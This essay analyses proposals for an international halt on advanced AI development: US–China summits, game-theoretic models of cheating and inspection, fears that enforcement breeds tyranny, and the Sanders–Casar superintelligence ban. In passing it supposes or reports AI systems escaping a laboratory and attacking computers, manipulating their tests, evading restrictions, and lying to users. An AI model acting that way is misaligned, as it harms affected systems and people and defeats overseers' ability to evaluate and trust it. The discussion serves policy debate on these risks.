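By September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were urging the United States to coordinate a slowdown with China. Both governments rejected the idea before their leaders met, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering". Governments' public statements do not always match their private views, but these suggest that both consider the risk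 far too low to justify a halt.

Many Chinese observers also doubted American motives, seeing the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to protect the American lead. Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts an exchange between an American and a counterpart in Beijing. The American reminded the counterpart that the United States and the Soviet Union eventually learned to coordinate on nuclear weapons, and the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Proponents of a halt often cite Cold War arms control as a hopeful precedent, but a Chinese official may associate it with the Soviet collapse.

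Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Trump had posted that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. According to China's account of the talks, which Stan quotes, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. By the same account, Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that they should cooperate more.

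The White House then announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about machines smarter than people. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue", according to the comparison of the two texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

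The incident channel could be useful if, for example, an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, because a quick explanation might stop China from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that the threshold for using the channel and the kind of notice each side would give were unclear. The channel also relies on each government to report its own accidents, so it could build trust only slowly, and only if both governments turned out to have reported honestly.

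The American government still ruled out anything like an international agency. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A treaty run only by the US and China, like MIRI's November draft, might technically avoid this objection, but it would still bind American companies and admit Chinese inspectors.

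The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of the meeting differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails. China's foreign ministry said that Xi had called for coordination against AI security risks and that Trump favoured cooperation. But the ministry described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On the same day, Trump told the wider summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation that could stifle AI.

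The most concrete claim came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. Compliance would be very hard to check, because an officer who approves every AI recommendation within a second would still count as involved. The agreement also restricts only how armies use AI, and doesn't slow the development of more capable systems.

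Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, however, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. In the interview about military AI, Bessent said a continued American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. According to AsiaOne, the best Nvidia chip that China could still buy under licence was the H200. Bessent said Chinese firms had ordered few of them while they tried to build their own.

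Export controls would help enforce a halt by limiting how many chips China could use in secret and giving American officials practice at tracking them. But they also make a halt harder to negotiate, because a Chinese government that already regards the controls as containment could see a treaty built on chip tracking as more of the same. Asia Times described a Chinese consensus that further controls would only push the country's firms towards self-sufficiency. If that happens, more of the world's chips will come from factories that China alone can open to inspectors.

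Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. So far they have not agreed to anything that would let either country inspect the other, and there is no joint body whose staff or data handling anyone would have to trust.

### Can a pact work without trust?

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argued that the two countries can cooperate on AI without trust. Wagman used to lead Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, a field in which governments that distrust each other also have to cooperate. In Wagman's view, the two countries need not agree on privacy, censorship or military use, because neither gains from losing control of AI. Wagman proposed that they agree in advance on warning signs and on which work would slow or stop if those signs appeared. The signs could include AI doing more AI research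 by itself, models that try to manipulate their tests, and sudden increases in computing power. Verification could be imperfect as long as cheating was easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance was the better choice.

The halting game supports this argument up to a point. Suppose inspectors always caught a cheater early enough for its rival to restart and draw level. Cheating would then begin an open race instead of winning one, and its value would be:

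5(1 − *r*) − 100*r* = 5 − 105*r*

This is less than 5 at any risk above zero, so even a government that put the risk at 1% would gain nothing by cheating. Early detection can therefore replace trust in a rival and much of the shared belief in danger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly compares agreements to find the kind in which the first defector's chance of winning rises least.

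If detection came too late for the rival to catch up, only a penalty could deter cheating. A government that put the risk at 4% would value cheating on a compliant rival at 5.6, so an average penalty of more than 0.6 would be enough to deter it. A government that saw no risk would value cheating at 10. If it had an even chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to be greater than 10, the entire value of winning. Small countries might face penalties that large, but the United States and China would not under a consensus rule.

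The threat to restart may also fail, because a government that fears a race enough will not want to join one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines this problem in a scenario where cooperating through a 36-month pause carries a 2.3% risk of catastrophe and racing from the start carries an 80% risk. At first, if the laggard broke the pause, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat would not be credible and no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. But at the assumed cost of monitoring, cooperation lasts only until month 10.4.

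If a race carried a 28% risk instead, the leader's threat would be credible from the start. But the parties would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last about 0.1 months, or 5.3 months at half the cost of monitoring. These figures depend on one scenario, and a leader could respond with sanctions or sabotage instead of restarting. Still, fear of AI can make a state less willing to punish cheating, even though it also makes the state less likely to cheat. This is an important limit on the halting game, in which a second racer adds no danger.

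Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, give another reason to doubt that monitoring can replace trust. Their model has two companies, but they note that it may also apply to countries such as the United States and China. Each company would stop if the other did, but cannot be sure whether its rival is rational or a type that never stops. If the companies have little trust in each other's rationality, both always race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. A government that dismissed the danger would behave much like the type that never stops.

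In the same model, faster detection can at first make the problem worse. When a company can quickly see whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for proof, so each prefers to stop second. Very fast detection solves this, because each then knows the other will respond almost immediately. The model predicts certain disaster partly because of its assumptions, since a constant risk will eventually lead to disaster if the race never ends. Its warning about intermediate levels of monitoring is more useful, because governments could probably reach those levels first. A treaty could reduce the problem by requiring both sides to stop on the same day, with inspectors already in place.

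Using Wagman's warning signs would also mean trusting somebody's judgement of risk again. Most of the signs would appear inside a laboratory, where outsiders would need far more access to detect them than to count chips. The two governments would then have to agree that AI was advancing "faster than safeguards can keep up", and each would want an interpretation that suited its own companies. A pact probably wouldn't require friendship or shared values, but both governments would have to believe that halting or restricting AI development was worthwhile.

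### Countries outside the two superpowers

A country that cannot win the race has less reason to cheat and less to lose from a halt. If such a country would gain 2 from AI that others built safely and nothing from a halt, a race would be worth 2(1 − *r*) − 100*r* to it, so it should prefer a halt at any risk above about 2%. A contender in the halting game will keep to a halt only if the risk is at least 4.5%. Countries outside the race might be easier to persuade, but they have little power to stop the race.

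Less powerful states would worry mainly about the powers in charge. A country such as Brazil would have to trust the United States and China not to trade away its interests, and believe their account of the danger without seeing the intelligence behind it. If Brazil had no say in setting the limits, it would also find it hard to tell whether they were meant for safety or to keep it dependent on foreign AI.

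China has offered such countries more than the United States has. Its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would set standards and help members obtain AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared rules, and China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times. These benefits could persuade governments to accept common rules, as access to reactors helped persuade them to accept nuclear inspections. But partners that depend on Chinese technology might hesitate to accuse China of breaking the rules, and Washington would be unlikely to trust an organisation that China founded.

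The United Nations has the broadest membership, so it has the best claim to speak for everyone else. On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Independent oversight would address the fear of domination by two powers, but it is what the American government has refused most firmly. A framework without the United States could still set standards and prepare inspectors, but it could not halt the companies closest to superintelligence.

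Smaller groups can move faster. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The alerts could give countries without leading laboratories some of the information that the United States and China would otherwise exchange privately. But the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

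## Whether a power to stop AI becomes a power to rule

Even if governments trusted each other enough to halt AI development, an effective halt could do harm, because whoever could stop AI everywhere would control a technology that every army and economy may come to depend on. Some critics fear that power more than they fear AI.

### The fear of permanent tyranny

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that governments would probably never achieve a global pause on AI development and would make things worse if they did. Belrose thinks the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would raise the risk of "permanent global tyranny", which Belrose considers an existential risk itself. Governments let most new technologies develop without a pause, so Belrose thinks anyone who wants one for AI has to show that the pause's benefits would far outweigh its dangers.

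The proponents' reasoning can also be used against a halt. If a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt, someone who believes a halt has a 10% chance of creating a permanent dictatorship could reject it on the same grounds.

A specialist in AI computing who advised the US government on chip export controls made a similar case in an online essay. The specialist thinks people would call some proposed controls on computing power draconian in any other field. Whoever ran them would be powerful, both because the controls were severe and because computing power matters so much. With democracy weakening in many places, a leader could use that position to lock in power permanently. The specialist thinks the result might be worse than extinction if it meant vast, endless suffering.

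Proponents often argue that the world controls uranium without tyranny. One specialist replies that uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the power stations and ignore everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips have almost as many uses as other computer chips, so inspectors may have to look at what users are doing to tell whether a chip is being used dangerously. The specialist spent months looking for a way to detect dangerous uses while keeping the others private, and concluded that there was probably none. Even so, some export controls and rules requiring companies to know their customers seemed justified to the specialist.

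The specialist's objection is convincing against monitoring how people use AI, but less convincing against limits on training. Under the US–China draft, most people would have nothing to declare, because few own more than 16 H100s. Inspectors can also often recognise training from the traffic between chips, without reading anyone's messages. But if a halt had to stop AI systems from doing AI research, somebody would have to screen users' requests, and the objection would apply in full.

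In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ways that a pause could go wrong. One was that a strong apparatus built to enforce the pause might push the world towards totalitarianism. Another was that an exemption for national security might move AI work from civilian companies to the military. The two together would be worse than either alone, because armies could keep developing AI while the apparatus stopped everyone else.

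Some politicians also fear world government. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). That week he also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If he is right, rejecting a global authority still leaves the danger that the winner of the race could dominate everyone else.

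### What proponents answer

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse centralised chips, monitored training runs and a system for tracking researchers, but they think the present course is far more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled economic, military or technological power, with very little public oversight. A halt would give societies time to build institutions that could handle such power. American supporters of a ban make a similar appeal. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said the senator's bill aimed to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people cannot control.

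Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence built soon, so this reply is aimed mainly at people who disagree. It will not persuade someone who expects many companies to reach similar capabilities at about the same time. It also needs an account of what happens after the halt, because the race could start again.

A short calculation shows why that matters. Let *p* be the chance that the present race gives someone permanent control, *h* the chance that enforcing a halt does so, and *s* the chance that someone takes control after the halt ends. The halt reduces the total risk of tyranny only if:

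*h* + (1 − *h*)*s* < *p*, which means that *h* < (*p* − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

Suppose the race carries a 20% risk of tyranny, and better institutions would cut it to 10% by the time development resumed. The halt would then reduce the overall risk of tyranny as long as enforcing it carried a risk below about 11%. If institutions had not improved, development would resume at the same 20% risk, and a halt with any risk of its own would make tyranny more likely. The reply therefore depends on how governments use the time, and the US–China draft does not require them to make any progress on the concentration of power. The calculation leaves out extinction, which is the main reason Scher and colleagues want a halt, so they could accept some added risk of tyranny and still favour one.

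Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection more directly in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* They argue that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that one more ban would add little to state power. They point out that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. They also want the ban to apply to governments, so that it would not reserve superintelligence for the state.

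The nuclear record is reassuring in that it shows a weak body like the IAEA does not end up ruling its members. But states settled for the IAEA and never created the much stronger Authority that Baruch proposed, and nobody has tried a body with real power over an industry as important as computing.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a ban is less intrusive if it comes early. Building a leading AI system today takes a very large number of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so officials could watch large data centres and leave everyone else alone. They suggest that if chips and algorithms keep improving, people might be able to do meaningful AI development on an ordinary laptop in ten years. Officials would then have to choose between inspecting people's homes and letting the ban fail.

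Delay does make enforcement more intrusive. But an early ban can stay less intrusive only as long as nobody finds much better algorithms, which is why the US–China draft also restricts research. The draft would leave chip owners alone only because it restricts researchers. The time when a halt would have been least intrusive may also have passed, because AI now does part of the research and a halt might have to cover how people use models.

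### Exemptions and head starts

A ban can turn into a means of control if the countries that enforce it do not have to obey it. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises gained influence from their exemption but have not been able to govern the other members, partly because nuclear weapons are useful for little besides deterring an attack. Advanced AI would help a government with almost everything, from designing weapons to watching its own citizens, so an exemption for one state or laboratory would be worth far more.

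Under the US–China draft, either of the two leading governments could veto an exemption from the training limits, such as one for a medical project. The veto protects the two governments from each other, but it does not protect anyone else from a bargain in which each approves the other's supposedly medical project. Such a bargain might not look like cheating, because both governments could say they had followed the procedure.

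A halt would also tend to preserve the lead of companies that were ahead when it started, because they could go on selling models far larger than newcomers could legally train. They would save much of what they now spend on research for new models.

Some leaders of those companies have been asking for more regulation. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, listed Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk among the technology leaders at odds with Trump over government oversight. If they wanted protection from competitors, a halt would be a poor way to get it, since they would lose the more powerful models that their investors are paying for. The protection would also be limited, because the best freely downloadable model is only months behind the leading models, at least in cyber capabilities, and anyone could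 go on running it during a halt.

Countries would find it harder to escape a permanent disadvantage. A government can download a model, but it also needs chips to run it. Under the draft, the United States and China would each have a veto over sales of the equipment that makes AI chips. A country like India could complain about their control of computing power as Gromyko complained about the American atomic monopoly.

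### A ban that grows

The best current example of how a ban can spread is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. According to Cappelletti, it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

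Sanders and Casar published a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, when they announced the plan on 3 September. The definitions had changed by the time the bill reached Congress.

| | Summary of 3 September | Bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ability that counts as superintelligence | Matching or exceeding people across "a broad range" of domains or tasks | Exceeding people in most domains or tasks |
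| Alternative test | Able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" | Able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
| Dangerous abilities in other systems | A new agency supervises their removal | Nobody may build or own a system with a listed "precursor" trait |

The new definition of superintelligence is narrower, as it needed to be, because some AI systems arguably already match people across a broad range of tasks. The word "undermining" in the summary could be read too broadly. An American government might apply it to a model that helped its critics to organise, although the rest of the sentence should limit it to systems able to disempower humanity.

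The precursor traits have the opposite effect. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, including for a company's internal use. They include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions.

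Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this would outlaw the leading AI systems now in use. It cites the sponsors' press release, in which they said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Independent evidence supports this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate it had measured between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development.

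On a literal reading, the charge looks correct. The trait of deceiving people might be enough by itself, since Scher and colleagues cite evidence that current models lie to their users. The sponsors apparently did not intend this result, because Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. His statements do not settle what the law would mean, but a court might agree with him by deciding that a model "automates" AI research only if it does the whole job.

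Few developers would want to test that in court, because the bill allows prison sentences of up to 20 years. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The September summary also included the "corporate death penalty" for companies, which usually means forced dissolution. If most leading models technically broke the law, officials would have to choose which companies to prosecute, and a company that had annoyed the government would have reason to fear being chosen.

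The charters would give officials a similar choice. A president who wanted the pause to continue could leave posts in the new department empty, since the pause ends only when the department is fully staffed. Another president could quickly fill them with friends of one company. The bill would therefore combine a ban, which requires few decisions once it is in force, with a licensing system that requires many.

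Some of the bill's critics favour strong regulation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to it on 3 September, before the bill's full text appeared, in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). He repeated his support for an AI agency and accepted that a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, might be necessary, but he thought a permanent ban by one country went too far. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who has called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, also preferred "a more measured approach".

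Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which does the same in turn. A ban on one activity could cause less unintended harm than a list of six traits. But when an interviewer asked how the new bill would work, Casar referred to the September bill, which, according to Reason, mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it. A narrow ban would still have to distinguish AI that improves itself from AI that helps an engineer write code.

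Definitions can also widen for honest reasons. The bill's threshold of 10^25 operations, like the limits in the draft treaties, would have to keep falling as algorithms improved, just to block the same systems. Scher and colleagues also expect that restrictions on research may eventually have to cover kinds of AI that their draft does not. An outsider who saw the limits tighten every year would struggle to tell whether officials were keeping up with the technology or extending their own power.

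### What inspectors learn, and what it is used for

In Iraq, inspections gave a powerful state new means to act against a weaker one. American intelligence used UNSCOM's equipment to listen to Saddam Hussein's security forces. But the United States was already Iraq's enemy, so the inspections increased its advantage without creating the conflict.

Inspections of AI could benefit the inspecting governments even without a conflict. Under the US–China draft, a Brazilian company might have to show its training code to officials from the two countries where its main competitors are based. Even if no data left the building, an inspector could remember a useful idea.

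UNMOVIC's partial remedy was to accept intelligence from governments and give none back. An AI body could adopt the same rule for inspections in most countries, but the rule would be much harder to apply to the United States and China because each would insist on checking the other itself.

Finally, a government might use the ban as an excuse for an attack it wanted to make anyway. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* Yudkowsky and Soares predict that nearly every government would join a ban once it understood that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its own leaders. They accept that if a government still pursued superintelligence, the others might have to use military force, even at the risk of war. They cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for such enforcement.

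The strike on Iran shows that a powerful state will sometimes bomb a programme it fears, but not that bombing preserves a ban, because inspectors were afterwards unable to verify what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium. Iraq in 2003 is a better test of whether a ban can become a pretext for war. UN inspectors from UNMOVIC had found no stockpiles of banned weapons, yet the United States invaded anyway, which suggests that honest inspectors cannot always stop a government from acting, even when they don't find the evidence it wants.

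AI could make pretexts for an attack easier to find. From outside, a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that runs a bank's systems, and an attacker could claim to have secret evidence about what was inside. The attacker could also gain from the attack itself, because destroying a rival's data centres would weaken its economy and army even if the attacker obeyed the draft's limits on force.

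Powerful countries would probably use force mainly against weaker ones. The United States attacked Iraq and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, but has not bombed North Korea's nuclear arsenal. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that a coalition including the United States, China and Russia could deter a sceptical government just by making its fear clear. They admit that a reckless leader might still gamble on superintelligence after hearing that it offered a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Force would therefore be most likely when governments disagreed about the danger, and a government that saw little danger would regard an attack on its data centres as aggression.

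### Which safeguards would help

Scher and colleagues mention three protections against abuse at home: control by several countries, narrow legal powers, and transparency. Other safeguards could apply to the international body itself, but several would make the ban easier to break.

The simplest safeguard is to forbid the body to develop AI. It could not build the capability it denied to everyone else, which was the main danger of a single permitted laboratory. But it would still control who may use chips. It would also have to borrow experts and models from the United States or China if it had none of its own, because inspectors need to recognise unfamiliar methods and may need AI systems to screen code. A better rule would let the body study and use existing models but never train more capable ones.

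Equal rules for the founding countries would not weaken enforcement and might strengthen it, since governments obey a rule more readily when the countries that wrote it obey it too. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows both the value and the limits of equal rules. All its members gave up the same weapons, but nobody punished Russia and the United States for missing the deadline to destroy theirs. To be equal in practice, an AI agreement would also have to stop a founding country accused of a violation from voting on its own case. The US–China draft does not, and the two governments might refuse to sign a version that did.

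Narrow definitions protect people from officials who want to ban something new, but they also make it easier for cheats to design around the rules. Belrose predicted that companies under a pause would exploit loopholes, for example by building models that use fewer parameters more efficiently. An agreement could let officials lower a compute limit quickly, using a published formula tied to algorithmic progress, but require a wider vote to add any new category of forbidden research. Somebody would still have to measure the progress, but governments could check a number more easily than a judgement about which ideas are dangerous.

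Having one body inspect and another judge would also help. Inspectors who did not decide on punishment would have less reason to exaggerate, and judges who did not run the inspections would have less reason to defend them. This would slow enforcement somewhat but should not seriously weaken it. Separating the roles restrains the institution but does not prevent member states from using force on their own. In Iraq, the roles were formally separate, with inspectors reporting to the Security Council, but the United States and Britain started bombing in 1998 while the Council was still discussing the reports.

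Courts could do more for individuals than for states. American judges can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and a developer could raise that objection to the phrase "could lead to" in the Sanders and Casar bill. A Chinese researcher could not expect the same help, because China's courts answer to the Communist Party. An international court open to researchers from any member country would protect them more equally, if governments obeyed its rulings.

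Courts may also be too slow, since a large hidden site could finish a banned training run in about a day. The best compromise would probably be to let inspectors order the chips switched off immediately, with a court hearing afterwards. An owner who won would lose some income but keep the hardware. The body could wait for a court ruling before destroying any chips, since destruction is irreversible. This would weaken enforcement only if an owner refused to switch the chips off, which a court could not have prevented either.

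Giving small states a vote would be fairer, but it would not reliably protect them. Every country's vote counted equally when the OPCW dismissed Bustani, and the United States still got the result it wanted because so many countries abstained. A large conference could also protect a state that broke the rules, if that state had enough allies. Small states' votes would do the most good on decisions that can wait, such as adding a category of banned research, and the most harm on urgent ones, such as approving an inspection. It is less clear whether small states should vote on the use of force. Outside emergencies, they have a strong claim to a say before anyone attacks, because they are the most likely targets, but the delay might give a violator time to finish the banned work.

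An expiry date for the whole halt would protect best against a power that never ends, but it would also weaken enforcement the most, since companies could prepare for the day the halt lapsed. A more careful version would set an expiry date only for the most intrusive powers. For example, the authority to screen users' requests or interview researchers might expire every three years unless members renewed it, while the limit on training stayed in force. If these powers lapsed at a time when AI systems could do research by themselves, the halt might still fail. But large training runs would remain illegal, and rivals of the government that let the powers lapse would have some time to persuade it to renew them.
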